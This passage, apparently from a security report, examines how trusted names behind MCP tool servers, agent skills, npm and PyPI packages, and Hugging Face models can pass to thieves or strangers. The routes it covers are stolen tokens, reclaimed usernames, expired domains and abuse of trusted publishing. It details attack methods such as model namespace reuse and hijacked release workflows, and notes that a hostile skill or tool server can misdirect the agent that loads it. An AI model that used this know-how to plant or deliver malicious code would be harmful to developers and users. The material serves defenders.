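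Analysts at OpenSourceMalware, which collects reports of such attacks, found that the developer's account had been compromised for about seven months. In March someone had rewritten the history of several of the developer's personal repositories and hidden a program in them that downloaded more malware. The analysts recognised an address used by GlassWorm, a criminal operation that has targeted developers since at least early 2025. They say they inferred the link between the March break-in and the October attack, and a second thief may have found or bought the access.

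If the inference is right, the account stayed usable through a major takedown in May, when CrowdStrike, Google and the Shadowserver Foundation, a non-profit security group, cut the channels GlassWorm used to control infected machines. Cutting those channels stops the malware from receiving orders, but a stolen login works until the owner or the service cancels it. LiteLLM's master key stayed valid for four and a half months after the company noticed the leak. A maintainer who sees no strange release in the weeks after a theft may wrongly conclude that the theft was harmless.

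### Defences of the publishing account

Two-factor login requires a second proof of identity besides the password, such as a code from a phone or a physical security key. This makes a stolen password useless on its own, and a security key also defeats most phishing because it works only with the real site's address. But the site checks the second factor at login, so a thief who steals a token issued afterwards does not need it. LiteLLM's owner token was of this kind, and Wang points out that it also bypassed the extra confirmation GitHub requires before sensitive changes.

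Short-lived credentials leave attackers less to steal. In July 2025, npm introduced trusted publishing, which uses them to publish packages from a build system. A maintainer tells npm which repository and workflow may release the package. When that workflow runs, GitHub issues a signed token for that run only, and npm checks it against the maintainer's settings before accepting the release. The maintainer doesn't have to store a permanent publishing token. npm also attaches provenance, a signed record of the source code and build system that produced the package.

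Trusted publishing protects against the kind of leak found on mcp.so, and with it MemTensor's workflows would have had no permanent publishing token to reveal. It does not stop someone who controls the repository, because the build system will publish and sign that person's code. LiteLLM is the clearest example. After attackers used a stolen token to publish malicious versions in March 2026, the company moved releases to a separate repository and announced trusted publishing on PyPI. In October the rebuilt system published and signed malware. Hades can also misuse a developer's trusted-publishing settings to release infected versions.

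*GitHub Tightens npm Publishing After Flaw Left 1,500+ Packages Vulnerable to Hijacking* (The Hacker News, 2026) describes a flaw in trusted publishing. Until a package's first release through this system, npm identified the permitted repository by its name and its owner's name, and ignored the permanent number that GitHub gives each repository. If the maintainer had renamed or deleted the repository, a stranger could claim the old name and publish the package without stealing an account or credentials. Bloom Security reported the flaw in June. Since October, new trusted publishing settings expire after 48 hours unless a successful release confirms them and ties them to the permanent number.

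Further controls can restrict the owner's account. LiteLLM's office device was a good control while it was in force because a thief on the internet could not reach it, but an owner could switch it off remotely. GitHub also has a setting that prevents anyone from changing a release after publication, and OVHcloud's chief executive blamed the October incident on the company's failure to enable it. The setting would have protected the five old versions, though a thief with the same account might still have been able to publish a sixth.

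Users can protect themselves without relying on the maintainer by waiting before they install a new version. Some package managers can refuse any version that is less than, say, a day old, which gives researchers time to find malware first. A one-day wait would have protected users in three cases from 2026. The SANS Internet Storm Center describes a poisoned Visual Studio Code extension that was available for about 18 minutes, and malicious versions of a Microsoft library for Python that appeared within about 35 minutes. The malicious LiteLLM package was on PyPI for less than two hours.

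Waiting to install updates protects less against a patient attacker. The event-stream code went unnoticed for eleven weeks and the Essential Plugin backdoor for eight months, and few users would postpone every update that long. Waiting also delays fixes for serious flaws, and if users make an exception for urgent security fixes, a thief can label the malware as one. The OVHcloud attack would also have passed a simple age check, because the altered files belonged to versions that had been out for some time. Users of a remote server cannot wait, because the operator decides when new code goes live.

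### An unchanged name and history

After a theft, the registry lists the new release under the same account as all the earlier ones, whereas other changes of control usually leave a new name somewhere, as at Essential Plugin and xz. In the LiteLLM case, the registry even showed that one engineer had started the release and another had approved it.

Thieves can also make malicious code look like a colleague's change from months ago in a repository's history. GlassWorm's malware uses stolen GitHub tokens to replace code in a victim's repositories while keeping each commit's original details, such as its author and date, according to RH-ISAC's *Glassworm Malware Targets Developers Through npm, PyPI, OpenVSX, and GitHub*.

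The remaining traces are in places most users never check. The June releases on PyPI had no matching versions on GitHub. Zanki (2026) later found, in *New Evidence Shows LiteLLM Secret-Stealing Workflows Ran 11 Days Before Supply Chain Attack*, that the workflows that stole secrets at LiteLLM ran 11 days before the malicious release. According to Bisi (2026), in *OVHcloud CLI Supply Chain Compromise*, the customer who caught the OVHcloud attack had recorded the genuine file's fingerprint and automatically compared each new download with it. Bisi adds that a fingerprint published beside the download is less help, because a thief who can replace one file can often replace the other.

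A careful user is most likely to look up the publisher's reputation, which none of these checks involves. Suppose a thief uses a stolen token to release a new version of the mail server. A user who investigates before updating will find the right account, years of honest releases and a maintainer who still answers questions. All of that is genuine, and Alice may not yet know that the latest version isn't hers.

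## Expired domains and reusable account names

A stranger can also gain control of a trusted name after its owner has given it up. People keep a GitHub username only while the account is open, and an internet domain only while they pay the renewal fee. After that, somebody else may be able to register the same name without the old owner's consent or a stolen password. Registries, web pages and client configurations will still contain the name, so a user who follows an old link to Alice's mail server may reach a server run by a stranger.

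### Deleted and renamed GitHub accounts

If Alice deletes her GitHub account, GitHub deletes her repositories too, and links to her mail server's repository, alice/mail-server, stop working. According to GitHub's *Personal account reference*, anyone can take her username after 90 days. The new holder of "alice" can then create a repository called "mail-server", and the old links will lead to the new holder's code.

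A rename is harder to notice because GitHub redirects the old links. If Alice changes her username to "alice-dev", requests for alice/mail-server go to the new location, so her users have no reason to correct their links. Anyone can then claim her old username, and GitHub's *Username changes* gives no waiting period. If the new holder creates a repository named mail-server, the redirect ends and the old links lead to that repository. GitHub warns of this and recommends updating saved repository addresses after a rename, but Alice can't do that on the machines of users she doesn't know.

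As a safeguard for popular projects, when an owner deletes their account, GitHub permanently retires the combination of owner name and repository name for any public repository that people cloned (copied) more than 100 times in the week before. It does the same for repositories with more than 100 uses of GitHub's automated workflows in that week, and for those listed on GitHub's marketplace for workflow components. GitHub's *Username reference* gives the same limits for renames. Anyone who later tries to create a repository under a retired combination gets an error message.

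This rule protects alice/mail-server but not the username, so a service that identifies Alice by username alone could mistake the new holder for her. It also counts only one week of copying, so any popularity a project gains after the rename, while the redirect still sends people to it, is ignored. The count covers copies of the repository, but users who start Alice's server with npx download it from npm. A server could therefore have thousands of users and still fall below GitHub's limit.

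A reclaimed GitHub username puts at risk anyone whose software comes from that address, including new users who follow a registry's link and existing users whose client or update command fetches code from the repository. Someone who runs the npm package is not directly affected, because npm has its own accounts. Someone running a copy downloaded earlier is not affected until the next update.

### Tool servers with claimable names

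Li and Gao measured how often registries link to such names. They collected 67,057 servers from six registries in June and July 2025. Two of the registries, npm and Smithery, store the servers' files themselves, so the researchers looked for claimable names in the other four, which only link to servers.

They first requested every link and found 1,379 that led nowhere. Then they used GitHub's public interface to check whether the account named in each dead link still existed. In 212 cases, about 15 percent, it did not. They ran the same check on the links that still worked and found 304 that worked only because GitHub redirected them from a username that nobody held.

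| Registry | Share of links that were dead | Dead links under a free username | Working links redirected from a free username |
|---|---|---|---|
| mcp.so | 6.75% | 111 | 98 |
| MCP Market | 3.30% | 95 | 50 |
| MCP Store | 0.18% | 5 | 155 |
| Pulse MCP | 0.14% | 1 | 1 |
| All four | 1,379 links | 212 | 304 |

MCP Store had very few of the dead links but about half of the redirected ones. A registry that regularly removed broken links would remove the 212 dead links but keep all 304 redirected ones, because a redirected link passes any check that it works. To find the redirected links, the registry would have to compare the username in its own record with the one in the link's final address.

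In 139 of the 304 cases, the server also had a newer listing under the developer's new username. MCP Market, for example, listed a server called Share twice, once under each username. Users who picked the older entry still received the developer's own code, but only because nobody had yet claimed the old username.

The two groups total 516 listings, or about 1 percent of the 52,539 in the four registries. The number of separate servers is probably smaller, because many servers appear in more than one registry and the total includes these duplicates. Li and Gao also inferred that the names were available, without trying to register any. GitHub's response shows that no account currently has the name, but not whether the 90 days have passed or whether GitHub has retired the repository name. Availability is also uncertain for the 2,548 entries in the official registry whose repositories Kraishan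 could not find, since a missing repository often belongs to an account that still exists.

Li and Gao built these checks into MCPInspect, a tool that examines a server before the user installs it. It warns the user if the link is dead or the username is available to register. But an owner can rename an account after a clean result, and a tool that runs only before installation will not catch that.

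### A direct test with agent skills

*Context Matters* (Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) tested whether GitHub's retirement rule closes the gap for agent skills, which are packaged instructions, sometimes with scripts, that an agent loads when a task needs them. Skills differ from tool servers, but people find both through catalogues that mostly link to GitHub, and a hostile version of either can misdirect the agent.

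The researchers collected 238,180 different skills from GitHub and three marketplaces. One marketplace, ClawHub, hosts and distributes skills itself. The other two, Skills.sh and SkillsDirectory, link to GitHub repositories, and their command-line tools download a skill from there when a user installs it. The researchers found that 21,800 skills in the marketplaces' indexes were no longer in the repositories their listings linked to.

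To test a free username, the researchers registered it and typed the old repository's name into GitHub's form for new repositories, but did not create the repository. GitHub's response showed whether it had retired the name. The existing redirect kept working, so no user received anything different. Because GitHub does not allow automated registration, the researchers had to create each account by hand, and they limited the test to repositories with at least five stars.

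Seven repositories were open to takeover, and together they supplied 121 skills. Five of them supplied 77 skills on Skills.sh, and the other two supplied 44 on SkillsDirectory. The most popular repository had 159 stars. Skills.sh publishes download counts, and half of the hijackable skills there had 25 downloads or fewer, while the most downloaded had 2,032.

These results suggest that retirement protects the best-known projects and that the names still open mostly belong to small ones. Seven is a minimum, however, because nobody tested the repositories with fewer than five stars, where retirement is least likely to apply. The skill with 2,032 downloads also shows that a moderately popular project can be left unprotected. For tool servers, the test makes Li and Gao's inference more plausible, since some free usernames do allow a stranger to recreate the repository, but it doesn't show how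 many of their 516 listings were open in this way.

Holzbauer and colleagues kept the usernames they had registered, so nobody else can claim those names while the researchers hold them. They also told the marketplaces about the problem and recommended distributing skills directly, as ClawHub does. A marketplace that stores its own copy of a skill can keep supplying it after the original repository disappears, and that copy does not change if a stranger recreates the repository.

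### Reused model names on Hugging Face

The most complete demonstration comes from Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Like a GitHub repository, each model has a full name made up of its author's name and its own, and programs use this full name to download it. *Model Namespace Reuse* (Saraf and Balassiano, 2025) reports that when an author deletes an account, Hugging Face makes the author's name available again, and whoever registers it can upload a different model under the old full name.

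As on GitHub, users get more warning of a deletion than of a transfer. After a deletion, programs that request the model fail until somebody recreates it, so a careful developer may investigate. After a transfer, Hugging Face redirects requests for the model's old name. The redirect still works if the former author then deletes the old account, so nobody sees an interruption. But if a stranger registers the old account name and uploads a model, the redirect breaks and programs start downloading the stranger's model instead of the genuine one.

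Saraf and Balassiano of Unit 42 tried this on two large cloud services. Google's Vertex AI lets customers choose a Hugging Face model from a catalogue and run it on Google's machines. A green tick marked the models that Google had verified could run there. The researchers found several ticked models whose authors' accounts no longer existed. They registered one of these account names and uploaded a model under the old name, with hidden code that connected back to their own computer. When Vertex AI ran the model, they gained access to its container, which had limited rights in Google's cloud. They then removed the hidden code. A similar test on Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry also gave them access.

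The tick was accurate when Google awarded it, but it referred to a name that later led to a different model. After the researchers reported the problem in February 2025, Google began scanning its catalogue daily for models whose authors had disappeared. It marks these as unverified and no longer lets customers deploy them from the catalogue. This protects Google's customers, but Saraf and Balassiano also found reusable model names written into the code of thousands of open-source projects, whose maintainers have to find and replace the names themselves.

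### Malicious code under a name still in use

Malicious code can appear under a familiar name even when nobody has claimed an abandoned one. On 29 October 2026, the code editor Cursor's extension marketplace supplied a malicious copy of Anthropic's Claude Code extension under the genuine identifier, "anthropic.claude-code". Cursor's *Security notice* reports that this lasted about 11 hours and affected no more than 5,000 users. The malicious copy tried to give the attacker lasting remote access to users' machines, but on most machines, errors in its code and a lack of administrator rights prevented the attacker from logging in.

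Anthropic had never given up the name, and nobody had broken into its publishing account. Rojas (2026) explains in *Cursor traces marketplace breach to stolen Fireworks AI credential* that the attacker began with an access key that Cursor had issued to Fireworks, a company that runs AI models for others. The key opened a shared data store, where the attacker found more credentials, including one for the cache from which Cursor's marketplace delivers extensions. The attacker put the altered copies there. Developers who got the extension through Microsoft's marketplace or npm received the genuine version.

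This case was therefore a theft, like those at LiteLLM and MemTensor, but the thief took over part of the delivery system rather than the publisher's account. A check for deleted or renamed publishers would have found nothing wrong. A publisher can keep its name and still have no control over what a marketplace delivers under it.

### Lapsed domains

PyPI's *Preventing Domain Resurrection Attacks* (2025) describes the usual stages between a domain's expiry and its release. The owner can renew at the normal price for up to 45 days, then recover the domain during the next 30 days for a fee that often exceeds $70. After a final five days, anyone can register it. An owner who has lost interest, or whose renewal notices go to an unread address, can miss both chances to keep the domain.

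A tool server's domain may be part of its endpoint address, support the publisher's claim to a registry namespace, and handle the maintainer's email. If the domain expires, whoever registers it next can take over all three.

The endpoint affects existing users most directly. While the domain is lapsed, the client cannot connect and the user sees an error. Once a new owner sets up a server at the old address, the client reconnects and may send the access token stored for the original service. The encrypted connection looks normal because an ordinary web certificate confirms only that its holder controls the domain. A user who has been without the mail server for two months may be glad to have it back and not check who runs it.

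Alice can also cause this problem by moving her server to a new domain. Clients that connected earlier still use the old domain, so their users are safe only while she keeps paying for it.

Infoblox, a security company that studies the domain system, reports in *Drop Something?* (2026) that in the first half of 2026 buyers re-registered more than 50,000 expired domains a day under general endings such as .com, and around 65,000 a day with country endings included. These domains, which Infoblox calls dropcatch domains, made up nearly one in five new registrations. For .com alone, the share was 24.5 percent, according to Security Affairs' *Crooks Are Buying Your Expired Domains and Using Them to Deliver Malware*.

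Some buyers of expired domains want a good name for a new business. Others want what the old owner left behind, such as visitors who follow old links, e-mail still sent to the domain, and a long history that makes some security products more lenient. TechRadar's *Even dead websites aren't safe* describes a group that Infoblox calls Sable Squirrel, which controls more than 10,000 domains. Infoblox estimates by extrapolation that the group has spent over $7 million on expired names. It is usually difficult to find out who has bought a domain, because registration records often hide the owner.

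These figures cover domains of every kind, so they show how quickly a lapsed name may find a buyer but don't measure how many tool servers are at risk. An experiment from January 2025 better shows how software behaves when an address it relies on changes hands. The Hacker News' *Domain Security* reports that researchers at the security company watchTowr registered more than 40 expired domains, some for as little as $20, that criminals had once used to control backdoors on other people's machines. More than 4,000 backdoors were still trying to reach their old controllers and began contacting the researchers instead, who could in theory have taken control of the machines. The backdoors could not tell that the domains had a new owner, and a client that identifies a remote tool server only by its address has the same weakness.

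The buyer of a lapsed domain can also gain access to accounts at other companies. In the same month, Truffle Security showed that the buyer of a failed start-up's domain could recreate former employees' e-mail accounts and use "Sign in with Google" to enter the services they had used. The buyer could not read old e-mail but could access whatever data the services still held. If a start-up that ran a tool server closed without cancelling its other accounts, the buyer of its domain might be able to sign in to some of them.

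An attacker can take over a domain even if its owner renews it on time. In 2024 two security companies, Infoblox and Eclypsium, reported on a technique they called Sitting Ducks, which exploits weak checks at the companies that direct a domain's traffic. The attacker does not need to get into the owner's account. The Hacker News reported that more than a million domains were vulnerable.

### Maintainers' e-mail addresses

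Package registries have studied the e-mail route more than any other. If the new owner of a maintainer's e-mail domain requests a password reset, the request looks like an ordinary one from a maintainer who forgot the password.

In *What are Weak Links in the npm Supply Chain?*, Zahan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2022) examined the records of 1.63 million npm packages and found 2,818 maintainer email addresses at expired domains. Anyone who registered those domains could have taken over accounts with publishing rights to 8,494 packages. These figures predate MCP and cover npm packages in general.

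An attacker used this route on PyPI in the same year. TechRadar's *PyPl is blocking hundreds of expired domains to halt malware attacks* reports that the attacker bought the domain connected with ctx, a Python package, and used it to deliver malware. Because ctx was already in use, its users had no particular reason to distrust an update. The package kept its name, as LiteLLM did when thieves published through its engineers' accounts, but the ctx attacker gained access by openly buying a domain.

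After a first round of checks in April 2025, PyPI began checking daily whether the status of any domain in its users' email addresses had changed. When an expired domain enters the 30-day recovery period, before a stranger can register it, PyPI stops treating addresses there as verified and no longer sends password resets to them. By August 2025, PyPI had withdrawn verification from more than 1,800 addresses.

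Two-factor login also helps, because a new owner of the domain would need the maintainer's second factor as well as access to their e-mail. PyPI has required it since the start of 2024, but accounts inactive since then may not have it. Abandoned packages are therefore the most exposed, because their maintainers are the least likely to have logged in recently or to notice that a domain has expired.

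Even when an account has two-factor login, an attacker can claim to have lost the second factor and ask PyPI to restore access. PyPI may then ask for proof through the maintainer's accounts on other services. If those accounts use the same lapsed e-mail address, the attacker may control them too and be able to supply that proof. PyPI advises maintainers whose only address is at their own domain to add a second from a large e-mail provider, and to protect their other accounts with two-factor login.

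PyPI's check also works only if the domain expires. If Alice's former employer sells its domain while the registration is still valid, the domain never enters the recovery period, and PyPI assumes that both sides agreed to a legitimate transfer. The buyer can then receive password resets sent to any address at that domain still on file, including one that Alice forgot to replace when she left.

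## The case for tying approval to the publisher's identity

Most people who approve Alice's mail server have never read its code. They approve it because they know her work, or because the server belongs to a company that already handles their mail. On one view, approval should therefore depend on who publishes the server. It should remain valid when Alice fixes a bug, but lapse when somebody else takes control of what the server does.

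Tying approval to the publisher's identity would spare users many prompts. Alice may release a new version every week, but she will sell the project at most once. A prompt that appears only when the publisher changes is rare enough for users to take seriously. It is also easier to answer, because many people can say whether they would trust a particular buyer with their mail, but few can tell whether a changed file is safe. This approach works for remote servers too, where users have no file to compare. A named publisher has a reputation to protect or, if it is a company, a legal duty to its customers.

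However, a client can only check something that stands for Alice, such as a username or a key, and someone else can gain control of any of these.

### Signed tool definitions

According to *MCP-38*, MCP clients trust a server based on its web address or its location on the user's machine, and the protocol does not require proof of who runs it. The catalogue recommends that servers present a certificate or sign their list of tools with a private key. The registry would store the matching public key, and the client would check the certificate or signature against it before connecting.

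Bhatt, Narajala and Habler (2025), in *ETDI*, work out such a scheme in detail. The publisher creates a pair of keys, keeps the private one secret and gives clients the public one. Only the private key can produce the publisher's signature, but anyone can check it with the public key. The publisher signs each tool's definition, which contains its name, description, inputs and outputs, version number and required permissions. When a client receives a definition, it takes these steps:

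1. It checks the signature and rejects the tool if the signature is invalid.
2. If the user has never approved the tool, it asks for approval.
3. If the user has approved this version before, it compares the definition's fingerprint with the stored one and asks again if they differ.
4. If the version is newer than the approved one, it asks again. If it is older, the client's policy decides whether to allow it.
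5. It stores the version, fingerprint and permissions that the user approved.

A stranger who copies the name and description of Alice's server fails at the first step, and a check like this could have exposed postmark-mcp, the imitation of Postmark's server. But the scheme also prompts the user about every new version, even one that Alice signed, whereas a client that tied approval only to the publisher would accept a new version without asking as long as the key was the same. Bhatt and colleagues acknowledge that repeated approval could make the system tiresome to use. They also list the work of managing keys, the delay that checks add to each call, and the need for many publishers and clients to adopt the scheme before it helps much.

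The signature covers the tool's definition, but the program behind it can still change. In the paper's example of a hostile change, the operator of a wallpaper tool makes it search the user's documents without changing the version number. If the operator also leaves the definition unchanged, the signature and fingerprint still match. Bhatt and colleagues suggest adding a fingerprint of the server's interface, the formal description of the requests it accepts and the answers it gives. That would reveal some changes, but a mail server can send copies of emails to a stranger without changing its interface. The paper therefore adds a policy program that allows or refuses each action, which works only if every action passes through it.

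### Four meanings of identity

A publisher's identity can mean a readable name, a permanent account number, a signing key or a legal entity. The readable name is the one users see, such as "alice" on GitHub. GitHub also gives every account and repository a number that stays the same when the name changes. A signing key identifies whoever holds it, and a legal entity is a person or company that can sign contracts and be sued. They behave differently when a project changes hands:

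| Form of identity | After a rename | After a sale | After a theft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readable name | Changes, and a stranger may claim the old one | Usually stays with the project | Stays the same |
| Permanent account number | Stays the same | Stays if the buyer takes over the account, changes if the project moves to the buyer's own account | Stays the same |
| Signing key | Stays the same | Stays if the seller hands over the key | Stays if the thief has the key, but a thief with only a password may be unable to sign |
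| Legal entity | Stays the same | Changes if the owner sells only the project, stays if the owner sells the whole company | Stays the same, although the entity did not make the release |

A readable name is the weakest of these. The flaw in npm's trusted publishing arose because npm relied on repository names, even though GitHub also sent it the permanent numbers. Zorz (2026), in *npm Trusted Publishing flaw exposed 1,500+ npm packages to takeover*, reports that the exposed packages together had more than a million downloads a month. Bloom Security's researchers tested the attack on their own package by publishing from a second organisation that had claimed the abandoned repository name. A hostile release made this way would have had valid provenance. Golan Myers, one of the researchers, said it was unknown whether anyone had used the flaw in an attack.

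Permanent numbers solve the problem of reused names, but to detect a sale, a client must record the owner's number and not just the repository's. If Alice transfers her repository to a buyer's GitHub account, the repository keeps its number and only the owner's number changes. If the buyer takes over Alice's account instead, both numbers stay the same, and the client can't detect the sale from either.

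A signing key protects against account theft only if it is stored separately from the account. If Alice keeps her key on a device at home, someone who steals her npm password cannot sign as her. A project loses this protection if its build system signs releases automatically, as LiteLLM's did.

### How the official registry checks publishers

The official Model Context Protocol (MCP) registry already verifies part of a publisher's identity. Publishers must log in before they can list a server, and according to the MCP instructions, the login method determines which names they may use.

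With a GitHub login, the registry's publishing program displays a code, which Alice enters on GitHub's website. GitHub then confirms her account to the registry, and she can publish under io.github.alice. To publish under an organisation's name, she must be one of its owners on GitHub. Previously, any member could publish under that name and overwrite the organisation's listings. The new rule is safer, but the registry cannot currently verify ownership through the usual login, so owners have to publish through GitHub's automated workflows or with an access token. The token needs no rights over the organisation's code, but it is another credential that could leak.

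A publisher with a domain can use a name based on it, such as com.example for example.com. There are two ways to prove a right to the name, and both begin with a pair of keys:

- **DNS record.** The publisher puts the public key in the domain's DNS settings, which direct its traffic and which anyone can read. The publishing program then signs a timestamp with the private key, and the registry checks the signature.
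- **File on the domain.** The publisher puts the public key in a file at a fixed address on the domain's website. The registry fetches the file, without following redirects to other sites, and checks the signature in the same way.

These methods do not always identify the same person. Someone who can edit a domain's website can pass the file check without access to the domain's settings. If Dan, the contractor with Alice's hosting account, also runs the domain's main website, he could publish under the domain's name without asking her. The registry tries every valid key it finds in the DNS settings, so a former employee with an old private key could still log in until somebody removes the matching record. Because the GitHub method grants names by username, a stranger who claims Alice's old username could apparently publish under io.github.alice.

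A login shows that Alice has a right to the listing's name, but not that she controls the package the listing points to. The registry therefore also requires the package to name the listing. According to Model Context Protocol's *Package Types*, an npm package must include the server's full registry name in its "mcpName" field, a PyPI package in its description, and a container image in a label. Only someone who can release the package can add this marker, so a stranger cannot list Alice's package as their own server. The requirement is meant to prevent impersonation, according to the official rules reproduced in Glama's *Official MCP Registry Server.json Requirements*.

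The registry treats one format, the MCPB bundle, differently. The bundle's address only has to contain "mcp", and the listing must include the file's fingerprint. The registry does not check the fingerprint, but clients do before installing the bundle.

For the other formats, the marker shows that whoever released the package agreed to the listing, but not that the same people still control the package and the listing. If Ben gives his npm account to a volunteer, the volunteer's next release can include the same marker, and the listing will look the same. Clients may also make little use of what the registry has verified. GitHub lets a company restrict its Copilot users to servers in a chosen registry, but GitHub's *MCP private registry enforcement* warns that the restriction checks only a server's name or ID, and that users can get around it by editing their configuration files.

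### The address rule that the registry dropped

The registry once also required a remote server's address to match its namespace, so a server listed under com.example had to run at example.com. A contributor proposed removing this rule in November 2025, and the project accepted the change on the 17th. *Remove namespace match validation for websiteUrl and remote URL* (joelverhagen, 2025) gives little explanation beyond links to two earlier issues, one titled "Relax the validation of websiteUrl". The change also required encrypted connections, which every listed remote server already used.

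Augment Code, a company that makes AI coding tools, reports that the registry expected a server called io.github.alice/mail to have an address at alice.github.io. GitHub hosts simple websites at that address, but it cannot run a tool server there. Developers who ran their servers on Cloudflare or Amazon therefore could not list them under a GitHub name. The suggested workaround was to use a domain of their own, so the rule burdened those who had chosen a GitHub login because they had no domain.

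The registry dropped the rule for both GitHub-based and domain-based names. It could have kept the rule for domain-based names, but that would still have caused problems for companies that use an outside host. Model Context Protocol's *Remote servers* now explains that a listing's name proves control of a GitHub account or a domain, and that the registry does not check who controls the endpoint. Different publishers can list the same address, and the documentation tells users not to treat a shared address as a sign of common ownership.

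The change also removed an obstacle for thieves. Under the old rule, someone who stole the private key that a company uses to log in as com.example could have sent new users only to an address on the company's own domain. Now the thief can point the listing to any machine with an encrypted connection. The documentation still recommends matching names and addresses where possible, and a client could show users whether they match. A match would be good evidence that one publisher controls both, but users could infer much less from a mismatch because so many honest developers use an outside host.

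### A skipped check on container images

OSV's *CVE-2026-45781* (2026) describes a flaw in how the registry links listings to container images. The registry checks an image's label by requesting the image from the service that stores it. If that service refused because it had received too many requests, the registry skipped the check and accepted the listing. Any publisher could then list another company's image as the contents of their own server. The registry rejected every other kind of package when it could not complete the check.

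The omission was deliberate. According to a code comment in the full advisory, which Corgea's *MCP Registry* reproduces, the developers did not want to block publishers at busy times. The registry could therefore also skip the check during ordinary heavy traffic, without any attacker. The person who reported the flaw demonstrated it on a local copy of the registry and rated its severity as medium. The maintainers settled on low (3.5 out of 10) because an attacker could publish only under their own name and users would still receive the genuine image. They fixed the flaw in version 1.7.9 in May 2026.

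The low rating fairly reflects the direct harm, since nobody would have received altered software. But a user who relied on the listing to learn who published the image could have been misled, because the label was the only evidence the registry had. GitLab's *Advisories for Golang/Github.com/Modelcontextprotocol/Registry package* describes another flaw from 2026 that had worse consequences for identity. Separate installations of the registry software accepted the same GitHub identity tokens, so someone running a hostile installation could reuse a publisher's token at another registry and publish or change servers under that publisher's name.

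### What provenance adds

Trusted publishing identifies a publisher by the repository and workflow that a package's releases come from. According to GitHub's *npm trusted publishing with OIDC is generally available* (2025), a maintainer can also register an environment, which is a group of GitHub settings such as required approval before a release. npm's *Trusted publishers* advises maintainers to block ordinary publishing tokens once trusted publishing works, because a stolen token could otherwise still be used.

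npm has offered provenance since 2023, before it introduced trusted publishing. As GitHub's *npm provenance general availability* (2023) explains, npm checks that the source still exists whenever someone views the record on its website, and shows an error if the owner has deleted the repository or made it private. For a tool server, such an error may be an early sign of abandonment.

A client could use these records to tie approval of local servers to the publisher's identity. When a user approves the mail server, the client would save the permanent numbers of the repository and its owner. It would accept later versions from the same source and ask again if a version came from elsewhere or had no provenance. Someone who had stolen only Ben's npm token could then not reach existing users without triggering a prompt, while Alice's ordinary releases would never trigger one.

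### Malware with valid provenance

The main objection to this arrangement is that an attacker with access to the repository can produce genuine provenance, as happened at LiteLLM. It also happened in September 2026 to dforge-mcp, a tool server distributed through npm. *Attackers Abuse npm Trusted Publishing in GHAPPIER Campaign* (Mascellino, 2026) summarises an investigation by the security company CloudSEK, which named the malware GHAPPIER.

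On 9 September, someone used the maintainer's account for 105 minutes. The intruder could already change the project's main branch, the version of the code used to make releases. They altered three lines so that any change to the branch would start the release workflow, and 14 minutes later rewrote the workflow to publish without anyone's help. Their first release, 0.2.20, was too broken to install. The next, 0.2.21, contained the malware and remained the latest version for about 35 minutes.

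The malware was a single line in a large file. It ran when a client launched the tool server and eventually gave the attacker remote control of the machine. The release would have passed npm's signature check. As CloudSEK points out, provenance shows which build system produced a package, but it can't show that the code that went into it was safe. The company found no flaw in GitHub or npm. It suspects that the attacker got access through malware on a developer's machine, but could not confirm this. It found no organisation that the attack had compromised.

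Larger projects had the same problem that summer. On 1 June, attackers used a Red Hat employee's GitHub account to publish malicious versions of at least 32 packages, which together averaged about 80,000 downloads a week, according to Unit 42. BoostSecurity Labs' *Trusted Publishing, Untrusted Branch* explains that the attackers put a counterfeit release workflow on temporary branches. This avoided the protections on Red Hat's main branch, and npm accepted the releases. Socket's *OpenAPI React Query Codegen Compromised in Mini Shai-Hulud npm Supply Chain Attack* (2026) reports that in August, ten malicious versions of a tool for generating web code also had valid provenance.

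Supporters of the identity view can reply that provenance still forces a thief to use the project's own build process, which gives defenders more chances to stop them. It also leaves evidence, since the public log of signatures still shows which commit the attacker used to build the dforge-mcp release. CloudSEK recommends an alert whenever someone changes the conditions that start a release workflow. This would have warned the maintainer 14 minutes before the workflow could publish unattended. That is enough time for an automatic block, but a volunteer who is asleep would rarely respond in time.

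npm has also added some protection around the publisher. Maintainers can hold a release in a staging area until someone approves it, and GitHub's *Multiple trusted publishing configurations for npm* (2026) announced in September that they can approve it only after a malware scan. Since June, npm has also made an important account read-only for 72 hours after its owner changes the e-mail address or uses a recovery code for two-factor login, according to GitHub. This gives the real owner time to react to a thief who entered through a lapsed e-mail domain. It would not have helped dforge-mcp, whose attacker released the malware through the project's own workflow.

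### Android's same-key rule

Android phones have applied a version of the identity view for years. According to Android Developers' *How app updates work*, an update must have the same application ID as the installed app, a version number at least as high, and the same signing certificate, which contains the developer's public key. A developer who changes keys must include a proof of rotation, which uses the old key to authenticate the new one. Without that proof, the user has to uninstall the app and lose its data before installing a version signed with a different key.

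An equivalent client for tool servers would remember the publisher's key from the first approval. Alice could then release updates without users being asked to approve the server again. Someone who took over only her npm account, domain or old GitHub username would not have the key, so the client would treat their version as a different server. The client could also withhold the stored access tokens until the user approved the new publisher.

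Under this rule, if Alice lost her key, she could not sign an update or vouch for a replacement, so every user would have to approve her server again as though it came from a stranger. An attacker could take advantage of this by announcing that Alice had lost her key and asking users to accept a new one. For remote servers, the key could prove who signed the tool definitions or the answers, but users still could not check what the operator's program does with the mail.

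The rule also doesn't reveal a sale if Alice gives the buyer her key, because the buyer's releases then look exactly like hers. Storing the key in a device that prevents copying doesn't help much, because she can hand over the device. A proof of rotation doesn't help much either, because a willing seller can sign one. The buyer of Essential Plugin opened a new directory account, which an identity check could have detected. But if such a change had triggered a prompt on every customer's website, the buyer would have had a good reason to keep the old account.

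A possible reply is to separate routine key changes from changes of owner. Alice would mark a key rotation as "same publisher" or "new publisher", and only the second would make approvals lapse. An honest seller could then tell every user about the sale through the client, which is impossible on most of today's registries. A dishonest seller could pick the wrong label only by making a false statement in a signed record. This might deter an established company with assets and customers, but a developer who is leaving the field, or who published under an invented name, has less to lose.

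### Small and anonymous developers

Identity checks also take developers' time and money. A domain has a yearly fee, and developers have to store a signing key safely for as long as the project lasts. In September 2025, npm's trusted publishing worked only on build machines run by GitHub or GitLab, and npm issued no provenance for packages built from private repositories. A company can give these tasks to its staff, but a volunteer who maintains a free calculator server may stop publishing it. Some developers have good reasons to hide their names, such as a hostile government or an employer who forbids outside work. If clients accepted only publishers with verified legal identities, users would lose those developers' tools.

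A client can notice that Alice has been replaced without knowing her legal name. It only needs to recognise the same publisher again, and an account number or a key that she made herself is enough for that. The registry's GitHub login is free and works for a pseudonym. However, a pseudonym reveals little about its owner's intentions. Jia Tan kept one name for more than two years before publishing the xz backdoor, and a client that checked only for continuity would have detected no change of publisher.

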